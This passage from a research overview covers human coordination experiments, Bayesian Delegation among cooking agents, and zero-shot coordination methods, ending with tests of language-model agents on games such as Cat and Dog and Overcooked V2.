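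Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues found such a game by adding more High options. Players were paid only if they chose the same option, and four options paid 10 each while a fifth paid 9 each. Players had no useful way to tell the tens apart, so two players who each picked a ten would match only a quarter of the time and average 2.5. The pair should therefore choose the nine, but level-1 players should still prefer a ten. Large majorities chose the nine in Amsterdam, while people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The researchers suspected that other games in the Amsterdam session had taught players to look for the odd one out.

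In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) ran a more systematic test with 126 students in Trento. In each of 18 games, a student saw three circles, each showing an amount in euros for "you" and for "the other". If both players chose the same circle, they received those amounts. Otherwise, neither received anything. The first two circles were always mirror images or exact copies of each other, and the third was different. Students got no feedback until the end and were paid for one game.

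Team reasoning recommends the third circle in every game, because players who choose between the first two match only half the time. (Agreeing on a position, such as the left-hand circle, would have beaten a sure 9 only if each player had chosen the same one of the tens about 95% of the time, and players were far less consistent than that.) Level-*k* reasoning recommends the third circle only in some games. Faillo and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a theory as successful if the share choosing the third circle differed from one third in the direction it predicted.

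| First two circles | Third circle | Chose the third | Team reasoning | Level-*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10, in both | 9 and 9 | 13.5% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 9 and 8 | 5.6% | Fails | Succeeds |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 69.0% | Succeeds | Fails |
| 11 and 9, or 9 and 11 | 10 and 10 | 88.9% | Succeeds | Fails |
| 10 and 10, in both | 11 and 9 | 17.5% | Fails | Fails |
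| 11 and 10, or 10 and 11 | 12 and 9 | 19.8% | Fails | Fails |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 11 and 11 | 96.8% | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Over all 18 games, team reasoning succeeded in 11 and level-*k* in 12, and both failed in two.

The first row shows a costly failure to reason as a team. If everyone had chosen the third circle, each student would have earned €9. Instead, 86.5% chose one of the tens, in roughly equal numbers, so a ten paid about €4.30 on average and the nine about €1.20. A student who saw the better plan would therefore have earned less on average by following it alone.

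Level-*k* fails just as clearly in the third row. Level-1 players each choose the circle that pays them 10, so two of them choose different circles. Level-2 players foresee this and switch, so two of them also choose different circles. No level above 0 chooses the third circle, which pays both players equally, but 69% of the students did. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this, because students would have to dislike it enough to give up a euro just to avoid being one euro ahead. More plausibly, they wanted to choose the same circle as their partner, and the equal one was the only one that stood out.

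Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both team reasoning and level-*k* reasoning, and that the game influences which one they use. Students chose the third circle much more often when it paid both players equally, and less often when both of the other circles looked better. The evidence that unequal alternatives also push people towards team reasoning is mixed, because the effect appears in a statistical model of all the choices but not consistently when pairs of games are compared. Most students chose as team reasoning predicts in some games and as level-*k* reasoning predicts in the rest.

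Focal points show a similar pattern. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of students in Chicago to try to choose the same building, either the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. When the payoffs were equal, most pairs succeeded. When each player earned slightly more from a different building, pairs did no better than chance. The Sears Tower was still the more famous building, so a team reasoner should have kept choosing it. Andrea Isoni and colleagues later found that pairs in a similar bargaining game still beat chance when their interests conflicted, but by less than when their interests did not conflict.

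Equal payoffs mattered in another of the Chicago experiments, in which players chose among three slices of a pie, one of them a different colour. When the odd slice paid 5 each and the others paid 6 and 5, 90% chose the odd slice. When the researchers raised one player's payoff for the odd slice to 7 and left the other's at 5, the share fell to 29%, even though the change lowered neither player's payoff.

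Other evidence about labels favours team reasoning. The labels people choose when they just have to pick something are not always the ones they choose when trying to match a partner. A label with unpleasant associations, such as a single sad face, can work well as a meeting point because it is the only one of its kind. If level-*k* reasoning explained focal points, people would instead coordinate on whatever a naive player likes.

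One defence of team reasoning is that some people may do it naively. They look for the circle that would be best for both players and forget that two identical circles are hard to tell apart. More sophisticated team reasoners would expect this and avoid the third circle too. Faillo and colleagues accept that this mixture of naive and sophisticated reasoners could explain the main patterns in their data. It does not explain the Sears Tower result, because anyone who can use a landmark when payoffs are equal should be able to use it when payoffs differ slightly.

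Team reasoning also does not explain how long people will keep doing their part when others do not. According to the theory, every player of the weak-link game should choose 7, however large the group, but choices in the large groups fell to 1. Its defenders can reply that people reason as a team only while they identify with the group, and that a few disappointing rounds may end that. This is reasonable, but the theory then needs a separate account of when people identify with a group.

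That gap matters for inferring teams from behaviour, because inverse planning needs a prior probability that people are planning together. The games in the second and third rows of the table differ by one euro in one player's payoff, yet the share choosing the team's best option is 5.6% in one and 69% in the other. A model with the same prior for both games would be badly wrong about at least one of them before anybody moved.

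## Cooks in a shared kitchen: inferring who is doing which task

People who agree on a goal may still have to divide the work. Three hunters can all chase the same stag, but two people making a salad waste time if both chop the tomato and nobody chops the lettuce. Each needs to know which job the other has taken and whether any job needs both of them.

In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed computer agents that watch each other and use inverse planning to infer who is doing which task. They tested this method, called Bayesian Delegation, in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare meals together.

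The kitchen is a grid. At each time step, all the cooks act at once, each moving one square or staying still. They can't walk through counters or each other. A cook can carry only one object at a time and can pass it to another cook only by leaving it on a counter. The cooks cannot talk. They have 100 steps to deliver the finished dish, and the fewer they use the better.

A recipe is a set of sub-tasks, some of which have to wait for others. To make a salad, the cooks chop a tomato and a lettuce, get both onto one plate and deliver it. They can chop the two in either order, then plate either one first or combine them before plating. Every cook knows the recipe and sees the whole kitchen, but doesn't know what the others intend to do.

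### From moves to a division of labour

An allocation assigns each cook to one of the sub-tasks that are ready to start. With two cooks and two such sub-tasks there are four allocations, because the cooks can split the sub-tasks in two ways or work together on either one. Each cook gives every allocation a probability, which covers its own sub-task as well as its partner's.

Allocations that can be finished quickly start with higher probabilities. Each sub-task contributes one divided by its estimated cost, which is mostly the number of steps it takes, and an allocation's weight is the sum of these contributions. If splitting two tasks one way would cost each cook 4 and swapping them would cost each cook 8, the weights are 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the first split starts out twice as likely.

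After every step, the cook updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, as observers in the hunting models did for goals. It calculates the probability of the cooks' moves at each step by multiplying together the probabilities of each cook's move if that cook were doing its assigned task.

Suppose all four allocations are equally likely at the start. Cook 1 steps towards the tomato and cook 2 towards the lettuce. Each move has a probability of 0.88 if the cook is working on that ingredient and 0.12 if the cook is working on the other one.

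| Allocation | Probability of the two moves | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cook 1 on tomato, cook 2 on lettuce | 0.88 × 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Both on tomato | 0.88 × 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Both on lettuce | 0.12 × 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Cook 1 on lettuce, cook 2 on tomato | 0.12 × 0.12 | 0.01 |

If both cooks take another step in the same directions, the first allocation rises to 0.96.

With equal starting probabilities, the cooks could have reached the same result by guessing each other's tasks separately. Considering whole allocations is more useful when some start out more likely than others. Suppose each way of splitting the tasks starts at 0.35 and each way of sharing one starts at 0.15. If cook 1 steps towards the tomato before cook 2 has done anything to indicate its task, the probability that cook 2's task is the lettuce rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Cook 2 makes the same calculation, which gives it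 a reason to go for the lettuce.

At every step, each cook picks the most likely allocation of sub-tasks and does its own part. When somebody finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible, the cooks discard their old probabilities and calculate new starting probabilities.

### Planning around a partner and planning with one

If a cook thinks its partner is doing a different task, it uses level-1 reasoning. It predicts how the partner would do that task if everyone else stood still, then plans the best route around the partner. If the cook thinks they are sharing a task, it imagines a single controller planning for both of them, as in the hunting models, and carries out its own half of the plan. This joint planning lets cooks discover that one of them should pass an ingredient across a counter to the other.

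In a short conference paper by the same team, also called *Too Many Cooks* (2020), some cooks could infer each other's tasks but could not plan jointly. Two such cooks often got stuck because each stopped to let the other through, expecting the other to go first. Cooks that ignored their partners sometimes did as well or better, because one of them pushed ahead. Inferring a partner's intentions can therefore make coordination worse when both partners respond in the same way.

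### What happened in nine kitchens

Wang and colleagues combined three recipes with three kitchens. In one kitchen the cooks could move around freely, in another they had to squeeze through a narrow gap, and in the third a row of counters confined each cook to one half. They ran every combination 20 times with teams of two and three, and all the cooks on a team used the same method.

Four simpler methods served as comparisons for Bayesian Delegation. Cooks with fixed beliefs start with the same probabilities as cooks using Bayesian Delegation but never update them. Cooks with uniform starting beliefs do update, but they begin by treating all allocations as equally likely. Divide-and-conquer cooks never consider sharing a task. Greedy cooks take whichever task they can finish soonest and ignore the other cooks' tasks.

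| Method | Average steps, two cooks | Average steps, three cooks | Share of sub-tasks completed, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| Uniform starting beliefs | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |

The greedy and divide-and-conquer cooks did badly largely because they could not plan shared tasks. In the divided kitchen, they failed because they could not work together to pass food across the counters.

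With two cooks, learning from the partner's moves saved an average of 2.3 steps, or 6%, compared with fixed beliefs. The standard errors of the two averages are 1.4 and 1.6, so the difference could easily be due to chance, though a comparison within each kitchen might be more precise because some kitchens are much slower than others. With three cooks, learning saved 6.8 steps, or 16%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Learning also reduced wasted movement in pairs. Pairs using Bayesian Delegation undid a move they had just made 1.0 times on average, compared with 2.6 times for pairs with fixed beliefs, but with three cooks the two methods were about level.

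The starting probabilities mattered much more. Replacing them with uniform ones added 15 steps for teams of two cooks and 22 for teams of three, even though these cooks kept learning. All the cooks in a team judge the kitchen in the same way, so they usually expect the same division of labour before anyone moves. The starting probabilities therefore work rather like a rule agreed on beforehand, but a partner that judged the kitchen differently would not share it.

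Adding a third cook hardly sped up the work, even with Bayesian Delegation. But with most of the other methods, the third cook slowed the others down, and Wang and colleagues count avoiding this as a success.

### Why cooks that do not learn get stuck on the salad

Fixed beliefs are a serious handicap when the cooks make a salad in the divided kitchen. Neither cook can do every sub-task alone, so they have to assemble the salad in the same order. If one expects to plate the tomato first and the other expects to plate the lettuce first, each waits for a step the other will not take. Cooks with fixed beliefs do not revise their expectations, so they cannot recover from such a mismatch. Greedy cooks have the same trouble.

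Cooks that do not learn also get stuck when both are holding something. If one holds a plate and the other holds the chopped lettuce, one has to put its object down for the other to pick up before the two can be combined. With Bayesian Delegation, a cook can yield to the other as long as the pair still makes progress on one of the tasks.

In one run in the kitchen with the narrow gap, two cooks using Bayesian Delegation began with no agreed order for the salad. For the first seven steps they could only chop. Later, both dropped the idea of plating the lettuce first and settled on plating the tomato, then adding the lettuce. The order they settled on varied between runs.

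### Mixed pairs

Wang and colleagues also paired cooks that used different methods and had never worked together. The table shows the average number of steps that three kinds of cook needed with different partners.

| | With Bayesian Delegation | With fixed beliefs | With its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform starting beliefs | 36.6 | 38.0 | 50.4 |
| Divide and conquer | 59.1 | 60.4 | 71.6 |
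| Greedy | 58.9 | 63.3 | 71.1 |

All three kinds of cook did better with a Bayesian Delegation partner than with one of their own kind, but a partner with fixed beliefs gave them most of the same benefit. Across the three, pairs averaged 51.5 steps with a Bayesian Delegation partner and 53.9 with a fixed-belief partner. One cook with sensible starting probabilities seems to be enough to organise a pair, particularly if the other learns.

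These partners were strangers only in a limited sense, because all five methods use the same list of sub-tasks and much the same planning software. A Bayesian Delegation cook could therefore usually make sense of its partner's moves. The experiment did not include people or partners with unfamiliar habits.

### People as observers and as partners

In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether people's inferences match the model's. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of the 45 who had understood the instructions. Each watched six scenes of two cooks and made 51 judgements about how likely the cooks were to be doing particular tasks, alone or together.

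The correlation between the average judgements and the model's probabilities was 0.78. It was 0.69 for the models with uniform starting beliefs or fixed beliefs, and 0.17 for the greedy model. People therefore seem to start with expectations about sensible ways to divide the work and then revise them. In one scene, a cook carrying a tomato towards a counter might have been about to plate it or to chop the lettuce, but after a few more steps plating was the more likely explanation. The researchers chose *β*, the model's one adjustable number, to fit these same judgements, which inflates the correlation a little.

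Judging what cooks are doing from outside the kitchen is easier than cooking alongside them. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, independently built simpler cooking agents and had people play with them. Their agent infers which task its partner is heading for. If both would choose the same task and the partner is closer, the agent picks another. Unlike Bayesian Delegation, it cannot plan a shared task.

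Of the 111 participants, 28 played with this agent, 27 played with one that planned well but ignored its partner, and the rest played in 28 pairs without talking or gesturing. Each team made soup for 500 time steps in each of five kitchens. A soup was worth 150 points if the team served it immediately, and one point less for every step of delay.

People scored 122 more points per kitchen with the agent that inferred their intentions than with the one that did not (95% confidence interval 70 to 174). This is slightly less than the value of one extra soup. The benefit was greatest where the tasks were far apart, since a wasted trip takes longer there.

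Human pairs still scored highest. In one kitchen, some of them worked out that one player could chop an onion and leave it on the board for the other to pick up from the far side. This took the two players four steps in total, whereas one player doing the whole job needed eight. Lim and colleagues' agents could not have found this strategy.

Pairs made up only of agents also benefited. Replacing one of two inattentive agents with an attentive one added 27 points, and replacing the second added another 61. In Wang and colleagues' short paper, by contrast, pairs deadlocked when both cooks kept giving way. Lim and colleagues' rule makes this less likely because at most one of two agents can be the closer one, so usually only the other gives way.

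### Learning only from what everyone has seen

In Bayesian Delegation, each cook updates its probabilities about who is doing which task using only the moves that every cook has seen, as an outside observer would. It leaves out its knowledge of which task it has chosen.

This shortcut avoids the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs. If cook 1 took its private plan into account, its beliefs would differ from cook 2's, and it would need a separate set of probabilities for each level of the chain. When everyone updates on the same public history, one set can serve for all the levels. It works because each cook sees every move in full view of the others, which makes the moves common knowledge. (The cooks' probabilities can still differ slightly, because each does its own planning and the planning involves some randomness.)

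Even a mistake can become a shared plan. Suppose both cooks step towards the tomato, each expecting the other to take the lettuce. By the same arithmetic as before, each now assigns a probability of 0.77 to both of them working on the tomato, so each starts planning to work on it together. This may be less efficient than splitting the work, but they are following the same plan.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) applies the shortcut to players who may be selfish. One simulated player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other is also a Reciprocator. Suppose it can give up 1 point to give another player 3. It does so if its belief is above one-third, because three times the belief is then more than 1. It starts with a belief of 0.5, so it begins by giving.

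If Bob then refuses to help someone, he may be selfish, or he may be a Reciprocator who has reason to think the other person is selfish. To tell these apart, Alice has to know what Bob believed. She infers this by working out what an outsider would believe after seeing only the events that she and Bob both saw. Bob uses the same events to work out what Alice believes, so neither has to reason through further levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs.

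Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolving populations of ten players, in which successful types tend to spread. In one set of simulations, no two players met more than once, but everyone saw every interaction. Cooperation could survive even when more than 20% of actions were accidents, but selfish players took over when players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw. Everyone sees the same accident, so the players' beliefs still match. After a misperception, players disagree about what happened but each assumes that the others agree with them, and their beliefs increasingly diverge.

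### When part of the kitchen is out of sight

Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, adapt Bayesian Delegation to a kitchen split into two rooms. Each cook sees only its own room and a shared counter, so the cooks have no complete shared history of what has been done. New orders also arrive while they are working, so they don't know all the tasks in advance.

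Each cook has to infer both what its partner is doing and what is in the other half of the kitchen. If a chopped tomato appears on the counter, the cook concludes that the other half must contain tomatoes and somewhere to chop them. When a cook is uncertain enough about the allocation of tasks, it says who it thinks is doing what. Its partner uses a language model to estimate how likely that sentence would be under each allocation, then multiplies its belief in each allocation by that likelihood, as it does with the probability of a move.

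Groholski and colleagues measure a cook's uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the allocations are equally likely. A cook speaks when its entropy is at least 70% of the maximum. In the tomato and lettuce example, entropy is 100% of the maximum at the start, 76% after one cook has made an informative move, and 53% after both have. A cook would therefore speak until both had made an informative move.

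When the cooks could see the whole kitchen, those that could talk did about as well as those using a version of the original method adapted to new orders. When they could see only half, cooks that could not talk took 58.5% longer on average, or about 18 more steps, than those that could. The advantage of talking generally grew with the number of orders. A language model that chose moves directly, without keeping track of these probabilities, did not finish in any version of the test.

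The researchers ran each version only six times, with two cooks and at most three orders. The cooks could also send messages without penalty, and every message arrived, so they never faced the two generals' problem.

An agent can instead give up the shortcut and keep a separate record of what its partner believes. The agent in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) does this while planning several moves ahead. Two agents have to swap corners on a grid of nine squares. Two ordinary agents both head for the middle and get stuck, but an agent that models its partner foresees this and walks round the middle. Only one agent in each pair modelled its partner, so the test doesn't show whether two such agents would both walk round and collide somewhere else.

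### Ambiguous moves and late reactions

Some actions don't reveal which goal a person is pursuing. Pancakes and muffins, for example, both begin with mixing batter. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, argue that Bayesian Delegation gives such overlapping steps too much weight, which leaves its belief spread over several recipes.

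Their robot instead tries to bring forward the point at which people with different goals would act differently. For example, it might mix the batter itself, so that the person has to reach for either a frying pan or a muffin tin. The robot weighs what it would learn against the progress it would make on the meal. In cooking tests with up to 30 possible meals, it identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than Bayesian Delegation. The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of possible goals, that the robot and the person take turns, and that the person never switches goals.

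A cook can also correctly infer what its partner is doing and still fail to act on that. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies cooks controlled by a language model, which chooses a job such as chopping and then finishes it. The paper adds a Bayesian tracker that estimates the partner's current job. If the tracker assigns a high probability to one job and the partner then does something very unlikely for that job, the cook drops its own job and chooses again.

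In an open kitchen, the new cook identified its partner's job 79% of the time, about as often as an earlier language-model cook (78%). But even when the earlier cook was right about its partner, it did a job that did not fit 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new cook. In a kitchen where neither partner could manage alone, that rate fell only from 47% to 42%. In the open kitchen, the new cook reconsidered only two or three times per game with most partners. Cooks that reconsidered on a schedule, after certain events or on another model's advice did so far more often but scored about the same. Cooks trained specifically for the game by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most of the tests.

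In Bayesian Delegation, cooks reconsider their tasks at every step, which avoids this particular delay but takes a lot of computation. One simulation with two cooks in a small kitchen took about three hours on a single processor core. With four tasks available, two cooks have 16 possible allocations, three have 64 and ten have more than a million.

### What the cooks have to know already

Bayesian Delegation relies on someone to break the recipe into sub-tasks beforehand. A cook that did not know its partner was making soup could not infer that the partner was chopping onions for the soup. Wang and colleagues tried standard learning methods that had to learn the whole recipe without this breakdown, and the methods never succeeded with the computing power available.

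In *Too Many Cooks*, the journal version of the study, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) add that a cook cannot tell when it has finished its part of a shared task. For example, one cook may have to pass a lettuce across the counter for the other to chop. Once the lettuce is on the counter, the first cook's part is done and it could start on something else. But the model treats chopping the lettuce as a single shared task, so the first cook remains assigned to it until the other has finished.

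Wu and colleagues expect larger teams to need less flexible arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions. Conventions may matter in small teams too. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that in Overcooked many joint plans work about equally well, so coordination depends on conventions as well as on each cook's abilities. Two capable cooks with good routines for making a salad may still get in each other's way if one always plates the tomato first and the other always starts with the lettuce.

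## AI agents paired with partners they have never met

The cooks in Wang and colleagues' mixed pairs shared most of their software, but agents from separate developers may share only the task.

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which one learning program controls every player and improves its strategy over many practice games. This method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. But in a cooperative game, a high self-play score shows only that an agent works well with a copy of itself. To find out how well it works with other partners, researchers measure cross-play, in which they train several agents separately, pair them up and see how far the score drops.

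*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes zero-shot coordination, the problem that cross-play is meant to test. An agent has to work well with an independently made partner the first time they meet, without prior communication or joint training. The developers may agree in advance on a general method for making their agents, but not on a strategy for a particular game.

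### How copies develop private codes

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players build five coloured stacks, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. To tell a partner about their hand, a player must use one of a limited supply of hints, and each hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number.

Copies of an agent that train together can give a hint a meaning beyond its literal one. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) uses the example of a pair for whom "blue" means "play your leftmost card". A new partner would conclude only that certain cards are blue. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call this literal content grounded information. The rules of the game guarantee it, whereas the instruction to play a card depends on a convention.

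"Blue" and "red" work equally well as codes in the game. Suppose early in training one copy happens to hint "blue" just before the other plays its leftmost card, and the play succeeds. Training then makes both moves more likely, and further successes strengthen the habit. Another run, with a different random start, may settle on "red". *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 separate runs on a tiny version of Hanabi that has more than one workable convention. The runs did not all learn the same one, and players with different conventions miscoordinated when paired.

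### Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning

Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper illustrates its remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match on any of nine levers scores 1, and a match on the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. When paired with an agent from another training run, it has about a one in nine chance of matching, so it averages 0.11. Both agents would have scored 0.9 by pulling the tenth lever. Most of Bardsley's players in Amsterdam made that kind of choice when they picked the one option worth 9 over four worth 10.

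Other-Play leads agents to the odd lever by shuffling labels during training. In each practice game, the agent's partner is a copy for whom the nine equal levers are in a different order, so one player's third lever may be the other's seventh. Preferring any of the nine now earns 0.11 on average, and the agent learns to pull the tenth. In symbols, Other-Play looks for the strategies π₁ and π₂ that maximise

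the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where *J* is the pair's score and each φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so a code that depends on "blue" stops working. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents with independently trained partners and, in a preliminary test, with people.

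Other-Play requires the interchangeable labels as input, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. Other-Play also fails to remove conventions that don't depend on such labels. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore gives agents what they are both attending to as another cue. The original argument for Other-Play assumes that the players share no meaningful labels, which rules out the focal points that people use. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) makes that assumption explicit by asking which algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels.

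In Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets all past moves as if they came from a fixed strategy, usually random play, and assumes that all future moves will come from the strategy it is learning. If a random player hints "green", the hint shows only that the card is green, but the agent still expects its partner to make good use of that fact. Hu and colleagues prove that this method has only one possible result for a given starting strategy, so separate runs should produce the same agent. In Hanabi it scored 20.92 without any conventions.

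Repeating the process adds conventions one layer at a time. An agent at the second level interprets past moves as if they came from a first-level agent. If its partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

### Cat and Dog

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Cat and Dog, a small game introduced with Off-Belief Learning. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and has to name the animal. Alice can switch on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game. Alice and Bob share every reward.

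| Alice | Bob | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Does not play | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If both players take the light to mean "cat", or both take it to mean "dog", they win 10 every time. Let *q* be the probability that they read it the same way. When Bob guesses, signalling is worth 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*), or 20*q* − 10. This beats the certain 5 only if *q* is above 0.75, the risk threshold *p\** for this game. Strangers with no reason to favour either reading have a *q* of 0.5, so a guess is worth nothing on average. Bob should decline to guess, and Alice should remove the wall.

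Off-Belief Learning reaches this answer. Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so he takes the 0.5. Alice expects this, and she also expects him to name the animal correctly if he can see it. A level-1 Alice, who thinks Bob always acts at random, would expect him to guess blindly even with the wall gone, so she would end the game for 1 point.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models as text agents, which read the rules and chose their moves as they played, and as code agents, which wrote a program for both roles in a single attempt. The researchers explained cross-play to both kinds of agent and asked them for a high cross-play score.

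The code agents' programs averaged 9.75 in self-play, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with a program by a different model. If every pair of programs by different models had signalled and guessed, an average of −0.51 would mean they read the light the same way about 47% of the time, far below the 75% they needed. Text agents from different companies also scored well below 5. GPT-5.2 text agents averaged 4.50 with copies of themselves, and Grok 4.1 Fast text agents averaged −0.75.

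### Two "natural" conventions

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered taking the safe 5 points, but decided that "light on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light is an active warning, so the "natural convention" was that it meant a dog. GPT-5.2 did not consider declining to guess.

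Many code agents used alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but some agents put "on" first, which pairs the cat with the light on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which pairs the cat with the light off. Even a shared rule of alphabetical order would fail if one agent read the instructions in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently switched the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so no partner could have used their signals. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy in both roles.

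Changing the words without changing the payoffs also changed how the models played. When the researchers replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended it immediately.

In another test, the instructions told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This could have helped, because a model that always settles on the same convention can rely on its copy to do the same. Gemini 3 Pro was consistent enough to coordinate with itself even without being told. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it switched the light on for both animals, so the light gave its copy no information. Being told that its partner was a copy seems to have made the model more confident without making its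 signals more informative.

Hayler and colleagues attribute these failures partly to weak theory of mind and partly to a failure to notice that no convention exists, and they acknowledge that Cat and Dog cannot distinguish between the two causes. A model may also understand what its partner knows but fail to act on it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in a simulated household. On the harder tasks, the models correctly answered an average of 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge, but no model completed any task in all three attempts. The researchers generated these tasks largely from examples that similar models had failed, which exaggerates the gap between the two results. Gemini-Flash completed 22.5% of the standard tasks in all three attempts.

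Shared associations can also help agents coordinate. In one of Hayler and colleagues' card games, a safe choice guaranteed 8 points and two equally good codes yielded 10. Nearly all the code agents independently chose the alphabetical code, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 when paired. Other-Play would have ruled out that code as arbitrary and scored 8. Whether a convention is safe to assume depends on how many potential partners already favour it. The models judged this correctly in the card game but badly in Cat and Dog.

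### Newer models and written principles

Hayler and colleagues also tested newer text agents as Alice, with different amounts of reasoning before each move. The table shows how often they removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. The researchers found that longer reasoning made small models more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it.

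As a remedy, they propose a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, that developers could agree to include in their agents' instructions. Under the handwritten version, an agent should reject any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention. To spot such a plan, it can check whether a different code would have worked equally well and whether the players could have swapped roles. This follows the idea behind Other-Play but needs no list of interchangeable labels.

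In Cat and Dog, the text worked almost perfectly. Without it, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 points across the 16 ways of assigning them to the two roles. With it, every pairing scored 5 in every game. Showing the agents examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable. The average was 4.3, and several pairings still lost points.

The same text can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version with levers instead of animals, a pair that guesses wrong in the first round can learn the code from that mistake and still finish with 80 points. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 when each was paired with a copy of itself. With the text, both models gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and finished with 50.

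Avoiding arbitrary roles causes trouble when somebody has to go first. In another game, a bridge collapses if both players stay on it too long. The text greatly improved Grok's average score, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30%, because both players often stood waiting for the other to cross. Hayler and colleagues compare a similar game to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

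They also had a language model propose and test new versions of the text. The winning version was much shorter and advised agents to prefer actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It worked better than the handwritten text when Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, but neither text raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

### Programs that models test and revise

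Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much more encouraging results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (30 November 2026). They gave newer models standard programming tools, such as Codex and Claude Code, and asked them to write, within two hours, a game-playing program that would do well with independently written partners. The models could run and revise their programs but had no access to programs from other runs, so they could test their own only in self-play or with partners they wrote themselves. The finished program played without further help from the model.

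Each model did this six times in separate workspaces, with differently worded instructions. The researchers then paired the six programs with one another to measure cross-play.

One of the games was Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and the requested recipe changes at random. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. Often only one cook can see the recipe. In the "demonstration" layouts, that cook can reveal it by starting the dish. In the "grounded" layouts, pressing a button displays the recipe but loses 5 points, much like removing the wall in Cat and Dog. In the "test-time" layouts, the cooks have to work out a code while they play.

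The table gives self-play scores first and cross-play scores second. The third column shows the best cross-play score of any trained comparison method.

| Layout | Plain self-play training | Best trained method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
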